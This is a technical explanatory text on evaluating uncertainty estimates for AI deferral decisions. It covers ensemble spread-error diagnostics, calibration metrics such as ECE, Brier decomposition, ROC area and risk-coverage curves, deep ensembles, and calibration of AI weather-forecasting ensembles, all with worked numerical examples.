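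Dirkson and Buehner explain why such cancellation can occur even without bias. For means, variances and correlations, exchangeability amounts to three conditions. Over all cases, the members must have the same average as the truth and the same variance as the truth, and each member must correlate with the truth as strongly as it correlates with another member. The gap between spread and error mixes violations of all three:

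((n + 1)/n) × mean ensemble variance − mean squared error = −(mean bias)² + variance bias − 2 × covariance bias.

This equation holds on average over many cases. The variance bias is a member's variance across cases minus the truth's variance. The covariance bias is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. In a sound ensemble, every term is zero, but large terms can also cancel to make the sum zero.

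In one of their simulations, the truth varies across cases with a variance of 1, but each member varies with a variance of 4, so the ensemble exaggerates every departure from the average. The variance bias is 3 and the covariance bias is 1.5, so the ratio is 1. The rank histogram is also flat. The spread is about 0.84 whatever the ensemble predicts. But when it predicts a value 3.6 above average, the truth is on average only about 2 above, and the typical error is twice the spread. When it predicts an average value, the error is usually below 0.15, and the spread is more than five times too large. Although the ensemble passes both standard tests, a gate that relied on its spread would be badly overconfident about extreme cases.

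A misleading result can also prompt the wrong correction. In another case, the members again have a variance of 4 and the truth has a variance of 1, but each member has a correlation of 0.9 with the other members and with the truth. The spread is 0.63 and the error is 1.0, so the ensemble looks underdispersed, and the histogram is U-shaped. Adding random noise to the members raises the spread to 1.0 and flattens the histogram, but the error stays at 1.0. The proper correction reduces the spread instead. Halving each member's departure from the long-run average lowers both the spread and the error to 0.32.

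Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose reporting three numbers instead of a ratio: the mean bias, the variance bias, and the correlation between members minus their correlation with the truth. All three should be close to zero. In the example above, only the variance bias differs much from zero, so the developer should rescale the predictions instead of adding noise.

Their simulations assume normal distributions, but they found the same pattern in real five-day summer temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member operational ensemble. In the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day, but the errors in variance and covariance cancelled. After they removed the mean bias, spread matched error and the rank histogram was nearly flat, yet the ensemble still predicted extreme heat too often. This is evidence from one region in one summer, so it shows that the problem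 can happen in practice but not how common it is.

### Testing groups of cases separately

Even the three-number diagnostic averages over all cases. Suppose that in half the cases the ensemble variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, and in the other half the variance is 1 and the mean squared error is 4. With a large ensemble, both averages are 2.5 and the ratio is 1, and all three biases can be zero. But a gate that accepts the low-variance half accepts the cases with the larger errors and sends reviewers the ones the AI handles well.

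The remedy is to group cases with similar spread and compare spread with error in each group. A binned spread-error plot shows each group as a point, with spread on the horizontal axis and root-mean-square error on the vertical axis. A sound ensemble's points lie close to the diagonal, and points above it indicate overconfidence at that spread. In the example above, one point has a spread of 1 and an error of 2, and the other has a spread of 2 and an error of 1. The plot would also reveal that the forecasts of Hamill's three students have the wrong spread, since those with a standard deviation of 1 have an error of 1.12 and those with a standard deviation of 1.3 have an error of only 1.

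Walt and colleagues found that their AI weather ensemble was too narrow, so they used data from 2021 to fit a correction that stretched the differences between members, then tested it on data from 2022. The overall ratio rose to about 1 and the rank histogram became much flatter. But the binned curve only shifted to the right and kept its slope, and the forecasts remained overconfident where the spread was low. The correction ignores location and weather conditions, so it adds the most spread where the members already disagree. The remaining overconfidence is especially harmful for deferral because low-spread cases are the ones a gate accepts.

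Even when the spread is right, errors vary widely from case to case. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, about a third of them exceed 2 mm and one in ten is below 0.25 mm. A weak correlation between spread and error therefore does not prove that the spread is wrong. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation. They expect spread to predict skill best when it is much larger or smaller than usual.

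Small ensembles also distort the plot. Suppose five members are drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 4 in every case. By chance, a tenth of the cases will have a sample variance below 1.1 and another tenth will have one above 7.8, although the expected error is the same in all of them. The binned curve is then flat even though the ensemble is sound. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examines this flattening and ways to correct for it. A simple check is to treat one member as the truth and plot the others against it. Because the members are exchangeable, this shows how far the curve departs from the diagonal when the ensemble is sound. A gate that relies on low spread without correction will still accept too much risk, whether the cause is a poor model or too few members.

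Grouping by spread can't reveal every fault. In Dirkson and Buehner's simulation of exaggerated predictions, every case has the same true spread, and only grouping by the predicted value shows that the extreme predictions are overconfident. The hospital should also compare scanners, clinics and types of tumour, because opposite biases can cancel out when groups are combined. Each group must be large enough to test. With 50 independent cases and normal errors, the estimate of the error has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a ratio of 0.85 could easily be due to chance. With twenty groups, one or two will probably look faulty by chance, so the hospital should choose the important groups in advance and check surprising results on new cases.

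The groups must depend only on information the system had before the outcome. Leutbecher illustrates this with two forecasters, Alice and Bob, who predict a quantity that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Alice forecasts that distribution, and Bob forecasts one centred on 4. Over 10,000 trials, Alice has the better CRPS, 0.56 to Bob's 3.53. But anyone who judged them only on the ten largest outcomes would prefer Bob. Similarly, a hospital that tests its ensemble only on scans where something went wrong will find it overconfident, however good it is.

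Rank histograms and intervals also require outcomes with an order. A diagnosis can't lie between "glioma" and "meningioma" the way a diameter can lie between two measurements, and the right answer to a question can't lie between two sentences. Numbering the categories doesn't help, because the histogram would change with the numbering. Yes-or-no outcomes do have an order, but as Haynes and colleagues note, the outcome is always 0 or 1 and the predicted probability lies between them, so the truth always falls at one end. For all these outcomes, the test has to compare stated probabilities with how often the answers are right.

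## Checking whether the uncertainty separates right from wrong answers

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and three signals each attach a confidence to every answer:

- Signal A gives every answer 0.80.
- Signal B gives 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.575 to the other 400, of which 230 are right.
- Signal C splits the answers into the same two groups as B but gives them 0.99 and 0.90.

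A and B are perfectly calibrated, since 570 out of 600 is 95% and 230 out of 400 is 57.5%, while C is overconfident. But a deployer who can tolerate an error rate of up to 5% can use B or C, but not A. With B or C, a threshold between the two groups accepts 600 answers, of which 5% are wrong. With A, the deployer can only accept all the answers, of which 20% are wrong, or none.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

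A reliability diagram plots each group of answers with similar confidence as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated signal's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. In a spread-error plot, overconfidence appears above the diagonal because its vertical axis measures error. B's two points are on the diagonal. C's points, at (0.99, 0.95) and (0.90, 0.575), are both below it.

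A horizontal line at the overall accuracy, here 0.80, helps show how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The further the points are from this line, the better the separation. A's only point is where the line crosses the diagonal, so A is calibrated but uninformative. Haynes and colleagues also add a small histogram of how often each confidence occurs. Without it, a reader can't tell a point based on 600 answers from one based on 20. If the true rate were 95%, a point based on 20 answers would vary by about five percentage points by chance.

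The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A and B have an ECE of 0, and C has 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.154.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. If the bins are too small, chance variation looks like miscalibration. With 1,000 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated signal has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with ten equal bins and 0.10 with a hundred. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases, and cites a proposal to use the cube root of the number of cases, which would suggest about ten bins here. But wide bins can hide errors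 that cancel out. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time, the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the more confident answers are right less often.

Language models cause a further problem because they state only a few different confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Switching from ten bins to twenty changed the ECE by up to about 13%, because moving a boundary can shift many answers into a different bin. With so few values, each can have its own bin.

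### The Brier score and its three parts

In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring probability forecasts by their mean squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

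This is lowest when p equals q, so the score is proper.

The same equation leads to the split that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Suppose group k contains a share w_k of the answers, all with stated confidence P_k, and a share f_k of them are right. The group's average penalty is (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging over the groups, with ō as the overall accuracy, gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(P_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k(f_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

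The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right, so it's the same for every signal attached to the same answers.

| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
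| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accepted at a 5% error budget | 0% | 60% | 60% |

A team that chose between A and C by the Brier score or the ECE would pick A, which can't support deferral. C's resolution shows that it contains as much information as B. Zhu and Ebert explain in their material on forecast verification that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

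Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term is also a difference between Brier scores. B is C after recalibration, so C's reliability term is its score minus B's, or 0.169 − 0.126 = 0.043. A uses only the AI's overall accuracy, so the resolution is A's score minus B's, or 0.034.

Siegert warns that the overall average is often too weak a baseline. One example applies the same split to the CRPS for forecasts of European summer temperatures. The resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when the baseline used the previous summer's temperature instead of the long-run distribution. The same can happen with deferral. If the AI gets 95% of typed invoices right but only 57.5% of handwritten ones, B may only be distinguishing typed from handwritten invoices. Deferring every handwritten invoice would then work equally well without any confidence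 signal.

The split also fails if nearly every answer has its own confidence value. Each group then contains one answer, its accuracy is 0 or 1, and the resolution reaches its maximum of 0.160 even if the signal is random. Grouping similar confidence values into bins avoids this, but Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

### The area under the ROC curve

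The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of right answers whose confidence passes each threshold against the share of wrong answers whose confidence passes it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area is 1 when the ranking is perfect, 0.5 when it is no better than chance, and below 0.5 when wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

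For B, a right answer is in the upper group with probability 570/800 = 0.7125, and a wrong answer is in the lower group with probability 170/200 = 0.85. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 0.7125 × 0.85 = 61% of pairs. The two tie in another 35%, so the area is 0.78. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this measure instead of the ECE because it doesn't depend on the scale of the signal, and stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

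A model can score well on accuracy and calibration even when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models for a confidence with each answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its ROC area was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in finding the 10.8% it got wrong.

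In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results for factual questions and found ROC areas mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. These figures come from GPT-4 and other models of that period, so newer models may do better. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an area of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% meant giving up 52% of the right answers, and even with 0.85 it meant giving up about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when the area reached about 0.95. Signal B has a similar loss, since reducing its error rate from 20% to 5% sends 230 of the 800 right answers (about 29%) to reviewers.

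But the ROC area doesn't depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose three systems each have a threshold that passes 71% of their right answers and 15% of their wrong ones, as B's does. The first system is right 95% of the time, so about 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. The second is right 80% of the time, which raises the figure to 5%, and the third is right 50% of the time, which raises it to 17%. All three can have the same ROC area, but only the first two meet a 5% error budget.

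### Plotting error against acceptance

The most direct test for deferral is to plot the error rate among accepted cases against the acceptance rate at every threshold. Machine-learning papers call this the risk-coverage curve. For B, the curve has only two points, 5% errors at 60% acceptance and 20% errors at full acceptance. A deployer can use the curve to find the highest acceptance rate that keeps the error rate within its limit. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports this acceptance rate as a main result for each signal.

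With a good signal, the error rate among accepted answers falls as the confidence threshold rises. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found this for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, whose error rate fell from 7.3% over all answers to 1.3% among the most confident 30%. The error rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat, so a stricter threshold would not reduce it. For DeepSeek-R1, the error rate rose from 14.7% over all answers to 44.9% among the most confident 30% and 88.7% among the most confident 10%. A gate based on this signal would do much worse than one that accepted answers at random.

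*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the AI's accuracy is a, the perfect ranking has no errors until the acceptance rate c reaches a, and an error rate of 1 − a/c after that. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the error rate would be zero at 80% acceptance and 11% at 90%. Real signals fall short of this, and the reasons can include poor ranking, randomness in the outcome, a model too simple for the task, a small test sample, or a change in the cases.

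### Why recalibration cannot improve the curve

Recalibrating C turns it into B. This removes all of C's miscalibration, but the acceptance rate at a 5% budget stays at 60%. The acceptance rate is unchanged under any strictly increasing recalibration, meaning one that keeps higher confidences higher and equal confidences equal.

Let c be the original confidence and g(c) the recalibrated one. Since c ≥ τ exactly when g(c) ≥ g(τ), the threshold g(τ) on the new scale accepts the same answers as the threshold τ on the original scale.

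Take any threshold t on the new scale that accepts at least one answer, and let c* be the lowest original confidence among the accepted answers. Every answer with c ≥ c* has g(c) ≥ g(c*) ≥ t, so it is accepted. No answer with c < c* is accepted, by the definition of c*. The threshold c* on the original scale therefore accepts the same answers. If t accepts no answers, the original scale also has a threshold that accepts none.

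The acceptance rate and the accepted-case error rate depend only on which answers pass, so both scales allow the same combinations of the two. The ROC area is also unchanged, since it depends only on order and ties. Shen proves this for stated confidence, and Rabanser and Papernot found much the same in experiments with image classifiers, where a standard recalibration method reduced the ECE considerably but barely moved the curve towards that of a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, helped most.

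Recalibration is still valuable when the deployer uses the confidence as a probability. Suppose a review costs $5 and an error costs $40, so the cost rule defers answers with confidence below 0.875. With C, the system accepts all 1,000 answers and the errors cost $8,000, while reviewing everything would cost $5,000. With B, it defers 400 answers, and the reviews and remaining errors cost $3,200. Calibrated probabilities also matter when some errors are more expensive than others, because a signal that ranks answers correctly by chance of error can still rank them incorrectly by expected savings from review.

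The proof doesn't cover every kind of recalibration. A correction fitted separately to each scanner or type of document uses extra information, so it can improve the order of cases. Rabanser and Papernot note that temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's scores for all possible answers at once, can also reorder cases slightly. Other methods create ties by merging neighbouring confidence values. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

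### Choosing a signal for one threshold

Suppose a fourth signal, D, puts 850 answers in its upper group, of which 92% are right, and 150 in its lower group, of which 12% are right. D is very good at identifying answers that are likely to be wrong, and if it is calibrated, it beats B on both ROC area (0.82 against 0.78) and Brier score (0.078 against 0.126). But 8% of the answers in its upper group are wrong, so at a 5% error budget the system can accept no answers using D, compared with 60% using B. At a 10% budget, it can accept 85% using D and still 60% using B.

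The area under the error-acceptance curve, a popular summary, doesn't settle the choice either. Franc and colleagues show that it estimates the expected error rate when the target acceptance rate is picked uniformly at random, but no deployer picks it that way. If ties are broken at random, the area slightly favours B, at 0.085 against 0.090 for D (lower is better). Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. They propose averaging the undetected errors as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. On that measure D does better, at 0.049 against 0.055 for B. Switching to it changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. They intend the measure for researchers who develop general methods. A deployer with a fixed budget should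 instead compare acceptance rates at that budget.

Ties limit which budgets a deployer can use efficiently. At a 10% budget, B could accept about 92 answers from its lower group, but no threshold can accept some of that group without accepting all 400. The system would have to pick the 92 at random. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that two methods based on stated confidence offered only 15 and 22 usable thresholds on mathematics problems, compared with 372 for a finer readout. On programming problems, one method gave its highest confidence to half of all answers. If too many of those are wrong, no threshold can meet the budget. Sample agreement has a similar limit because, with five samples, the share that agree with the chosen answer can take at most five values.

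Ties in confidence can also distort the test. A program that sorts answers by confidence may leave tied answers in the order of the file. If the right ones come first, the curve will show low error rates that no threshold can achieve. The tester should plot only the points between distinct confidence values.

### The discard test for numerical errors

A measured tumour diameter is rarely exactly right, so the equivalent curve for numerical answers shows the size of the error. In this discard test, which computer-vision researchers call sparsification, evaluators sort the scans by spread, remove the most uncertain 10%, calculate the root-mean-square error of the rest, and repeat with 20%, 30% and so on. If half the scans have errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm and half have 3 mm, and the spread matches, the root-mean-square error falls from 2.24 mm to 1 mm once the uncertain half is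 removed.

Haynes and colleagues summarise the test with the share of steps at which the error falls and the average fall per step. They recommend using both because in one of their examples the error usually rose as they discarded more cases, but one large drop between 80% and 90% made the average look good.

Like the error-acceptance curve, the discard curve depends only on the order of the cases. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) adds a reference curve that also tests the size of the uncertainty. For each case, the tester draws an artificial error from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the stated uncertainty, then calculates the discard curve for these errors. Repeating this several hundred times gives an average curve and a band of chance variation. If the hospital's spread were half as large as it should be, the real curve would stay where it is, but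 the reference would drop to half its proper height. In one of Pernot's datasets, from a model that predicts a property of materials, the real curve lay below the reference because the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. Dividing them all by that factor made the two curves agree.

Some software instead compares the curve with that of an oracle, which discards the cases with the largest actual errors first. Pernot advises against this for standard deviations, because even a case with a large standard deviation will sometimes have a tiny error. In the hospital example, an oracle that discarded half the scans would reduce the error to about 0.6 mm, but even a perfect estimate of the spread could not reduce it below 1 mm.

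### Why spread and error correlate weakly

The same randomness limits the correlation between spread and error, which Whitaker and Loughe examined in forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. Suppose each case has a true spread σ, the ensemble estimates it perfectly, and the errors are normally distributed. The correlation between σ and the absolute error is then

√(2/π) × SD(σ) / √(mean(σ²) − (2/π) × mean(σ)²).

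For the hospital's scans, σ has a mean of 2, a mean square of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of only 0.51. The correlation is this low even though the typical error is three times as large in one half of the scans as in the other. If every scan had the same spread, the correlation would be zero, and the ensemble would be perfectly reliable but as useless for deferral as Signal A.

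Grimit and Mass's *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* gives the upper limit of the correlation between spread and error as √(2/π), or about 0.80, which a perfect ensemble approaches only if its spread varies enormously. In real weather ensembles, the logarithm of the spread typically has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. With that much variation, a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53 if its spread followed a lognormal distribution, as in the paper's simulations.

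Whitaker and Loughe therefore expected the correlation to be higher where the spread varies more from day to day, and found that this variation helped explain why the correlation differed between regions. They also considered spread most informative when it is unusually large or small. Grimit and Mass's simulations of a perfect 50-member ensemble support this view, since spread helped least when it was close to average. A gate that defers the tenth of cases with the widest spread uses the signal where it is strong, while a threshold in the middle of the usual range separates many cases whose expected errors are almost the same.

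Hopson (2014), in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, recommends comparing the observed correlation between spread and error with its theoretical limit instead of with 1, and checking separately whether the spread varies enough to be useful. In the study's temperature and river-flow forecasts, statistical correction could make the relation between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but this removed some of the information in the varying spread. A deployer who corrects an ensemble's spread should therefore repeat the discard test afterwards.

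## Applying the checks to deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble usually have the same design and differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed the method in 2017, and it became the default way to estimate uncertainty in deep learning wherever the extra computing is practical.

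### One number or a whole distribution

In the simplest version, each network outputs one number and training minimises its squared error. The networks therefore all learn the same average for similar cases, so they may agree closely even when the true values vary. For example, if tumours that look identical on a scan differ in true diameter by about 2 mm, ten networks may still agree to within 0.5 mm.

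In the 2017 version, each network outputs a distribution, usually as a mean and a variance, and training minimises a proper score. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give the total variance of such an ensemble as

total variance = (1/n) Σ σₘ² + (1/n) Σ (μₘ − μ)²,

where μₘ and σₘ² are the mean and variance from network m, and μ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks expect in the outcome, and the second is their disagreement. If the stated variances average 3.75 mm² and the means have a variance of 0.25 mm², the total is 4 mm², or a standard deviation of 2 mm. Someone who looked only at the disagreement would get 0.5 mm. For a classification, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its members give each class, and the highest average serves as its confidence.

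### Why spread falls short of error

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, split each network's error into a part that all the networks share and a part of its own. Write the error of network i as b + dᵢ, and suppose that both parts average zero over many cases, that they are uncorrelated, and that their variances are β² and σ². When two networks' predictions are subtracted, b cancels, so the ensemble variance estimates σ² and contains nothing of β². The error of the ensemble mean is b plus the average of the dᵢ, and its square averages β² + σ²/n. The spread-error ratio is therefore

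ratio = √( (n + 1)σ² / (nβ² + σ²) ).

This equals 1 only if β² = σ². The errors of two networks have a correlation of ρ = β²/(β² + σ²), so the condition is a correlation of exactly 0.5. In terms of ρ,

ratio = √( (n + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

| Correlation between members' errors | Ratio with ten members |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 |

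Even a sound ensemble has correlated errors, because every member is compared with the same truth. If the truth is one more draw from the members' distribution, its distance from the centre is part of every member's error, and that shared part has the same variance as each member's own distance from the centre.

Training a deep ensemble does not keep the individual and shared parts of the error equal. The individual part comes only from the random seeds. The shared part includes faults in the input data, gaps in the training examples, the limits of the network design and, if the networks output single numbers, all the natural variation in the outcome. Adding more networks doesn't help, because averaging shrinks only the individual part. With a correlation of 0.8, a hundred members give a ratio of 0.50.

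None of this shows how well the spread ranks cases. If the error the networks share tends to be large where they disagree, the spread can rank cases well even though its size is badly wrong.

### River flow in western Canada

Gallant and Wilson found that combination in river flow forecasts. They trained ten long short-term memory networks, which are designed for sequences, to predict daily flow from a year of temperature and precipitation data and from fixed catchment features such as area and slope. The 269 catchments are on unregulated rivers in western Canada. The training data covered 1980–2005, and the test data covered 2013–2022, almost 878,000 catchment-days. Each network output one number and was trained to minimize a form of squared error.

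The paper reports error divided by corrected spread, which is the spread-error ratio turned upside down, after subtracting the average error in each group:

| Catchment-days | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 |
| Just above the median predicted flow | 3.5 |
| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 |
| Lower nine tenths of observed flows | 2.0–2.3 |
| Highest tenth of observed flows | 5.8 |
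| Observed flow above the 99th percentile of 1980–2005 | 10.4 |
| Observed flow above the 1980–2005 maximum | 17.9 |

By the formula above, a factor of 2.1 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.83, and a factor of 4.3 to one of 0.95. If the errors were normally distributed, a 90% interval based on the spread would contain the true flow about 57% of the time at the lowest predicted flows and about 30% at the highest. The problem affected every catchment, with the factor always above 1.

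The figure of 17.9 needs the most careful interpretation. A day falls in the highest group of observed flows partly because the river rose further than the networks predicted, so grouping by observed flow selects for large errors. In the highest tenth, the networks underpredicted by an average of 1.30 mm a day when Gallant and Wilson grouped days by observed flow, but by only 0.25 mm when they grouped them by predicted flow. A deferral rule can use only the prediction, so 4.3 is the better guide to how the spread would perform in practice. The 17.9 figure measures how poorly the spread covered 603 record-breaking catchment-days, which could be identified only after they had happened.

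Errors in the measured flows also inflate the factor. Hydrologists usually infer a flood's flow from the water level, using a curve fitted mostly to lower flows. Gallant and Wilson cite typical error bounds of 10% to 20% for high flows, and more for extremes, and argue that these errors alone cannot explain the factor's rapid growth. They also concede that natural variation would push the factor above 1 even in an ideal ensemble of single-number networks, so they emphasize its growth more than its level. That emphasis is fair for diagnosing the networks, but someone who uses the spread as the expected size of the error will underestimate the error by the whole factor, whatever its cause.

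For the lowest 90% of predicted flows, error grew roughly as spread to the power of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.41). A day with ten times the spread of another therefore had about twenty times the error. Multiplying every spread by the same constant cannot correct this, so the correction has to depend on the flow.

The ensemble's spread ranked days well in the discard test, but so did predicted flow, which requires no uncertainty estimate. The area between the ensemble's curve and the oracle's was 0.071, where 0 is perfect. Removing the tenth of days with the widest spread cut the root-mean-square error by 71%, compared with 86% for the oracle. Removing the tenth with the highest predicted flow cut it by 65%. Floods produce by far the largest errors in millimetres, so almost any measure that rises with flow does well on this test.

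Pooling the rivers probably also made the spread look more useful than it is. Within single catchments the area ranged from 0.024 to 0.470, and in about nine out of ten it was worse than 0.071. Among the highest tenth of observed flows, discarding forecasts by spread cut the error by 39%, compared with 33% for predicted flow and 79% for the oracle. The spread therefore adds some information, but not much. An agency that only wanted to send its riskiest tenth of forecasts to a hydrologist could nearly do without the ensemble.

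### AI weather models that learn their spread

Most AI weather models instead produce an ensemble by running a single trained network many times, each time with fresh random noise. Training can adjust how strongly the noise changes the forecast until the spread covers the errors the network makes on its training data, even though the members share one set of weights and so might seem likely to share errors. Whether this happens depends largely on the training objective.

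Suppose tomorrow's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees around a value that the network predicts correctly, and the members scatter around the same value:

| Standard deviation of the members | Expected squared error of one member | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.31 |

The fair CRPS is lowest when the ensemble members scatter as much as the real temperature does, unlike squared error, which is lowest when they don't scatter at all.

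Three recent systems were trained with the CRPS. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a global weather model from the chip company NVIDIA. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that covers both weather and climate. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness to Aardvark Weather, which forecasts directly from satellite, balloon and station measurements.

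Other systems were trained in other ways. *HRRRCast* (2025) presents a regional weather model that uses diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a forecast step by step. Yasuda and Onishi (2025), in *Probabilistic Super-Resolution for Urban Micrometeorology via a Schrödinger Bridge*, sharpened temperature maps of central Tokyo from 20-metre to 5-metre resolution with a diffusion model and a related method. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) did something similar for West African rainfall, using a network trained partly on feedback from a second network, the critic, which scored how realistic the maps looked.

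| System | What training rewarded | Spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bonev and colleagues | CRPS, with a term for spatial patterns | approaching 1 |
| McGibbon and colleagues | CRPS, with a term for spatial patterns | 0.97–1.00 at day 5 |
| Almeida and colleagues | fair CRPS | 1.03 at day 1, 0.93 at day 10 |
| *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* | squared error of the ensemble mean, and the critic | 0.92 |
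| Yasuda and Onishi | squared error at each step of the transformation | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| *HRRRCast* | diffusion | about 0.6 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the training objective does not guarantee calibration. McGibbon and colleagues found that their ensemble, though still trained on the CRPS, became too narrow without either the term for spatial patterns or a change that shrank part of the network. The West African model still reached 0.92, although its loss slightly penalises spread. The paper therefore calls this calibration a property of the trained model and not a guarantee of the loss.

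Diffusion models don't all err in the same direction either. Bonev and colleagues describe GenCast, Google's diffusion model, as mostly overdispersed and point to the difference in training objectives. *U-Cast* (2026), which presents another weather model, found its own ensemble too narrow at short and medium range. It ranked GenCast second for dispersion among the rival models it tested, behind ArchesWeatherGen. These findings are compatible because a slightly overdispersed ensemble can still have a spread-skill ratio closer to 1 than its rivals do.

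Choices outside the loss can also affect an ensemble's spread. Yasuda and Onishi tuned the noise strength and other settings to minimise root-mean-square error on validation data. If they scored single samples, as they did in their accuracy tests, this tuning would favour narrow ensembles for the reason given above. The ensemble's spread was still somewhat informative, and its correlation with the absolute error was about 0.32.

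### Perturbed inputs and the wrong source of spread

To raise HRRRCast's ratio from 0.6, its team plans to start each member from slightly different conditions, as physics-based ensembles do, and to add noise during sampling. Different starting conditions aren't always necessary, since FourCastNet 3 gets close to 1 without them. Its internal noise can also account for uncertainty about the starting state.

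Almeida and colleagues used two sources of randomness, so they could measure the contribution of each. Learned noise disturbs the network's estimate of the current weather, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, disturbs each forecast step. The ratio was 0.60 at the start of the forecast, when only the learned noise acts, and 1.03 one day later. A control experiment suggested that dropout partly makes up for the narrow spread at the start, so the total spread is about right but the two sources don't contribute in the right proportions.

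This matters if something happens to the inputs. The team withheld data from IASI, the satellite instrument whose observations most influence the system. Variance from the first source rose by 66–84% over the first four days of the forecast, but it was such a small part of the total that overall variance changed by only −3% to +4%. A gate that monitored the first source separately would have detected the loss at once, while one that used total spread would hardly have reacted.

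The evidence doesn't show that AI ensembles are always narrower than physics-based ones. In the same tests, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was too wide on the first day, with a ratio of 1.24. Dang and Mamalakis (2026) forecast rainfall three to four weeks ahead in *SimCast-S2S* and found both their diffusion model and the ECMWF system too narrow. In both, however, errors were larger where spread was larger.

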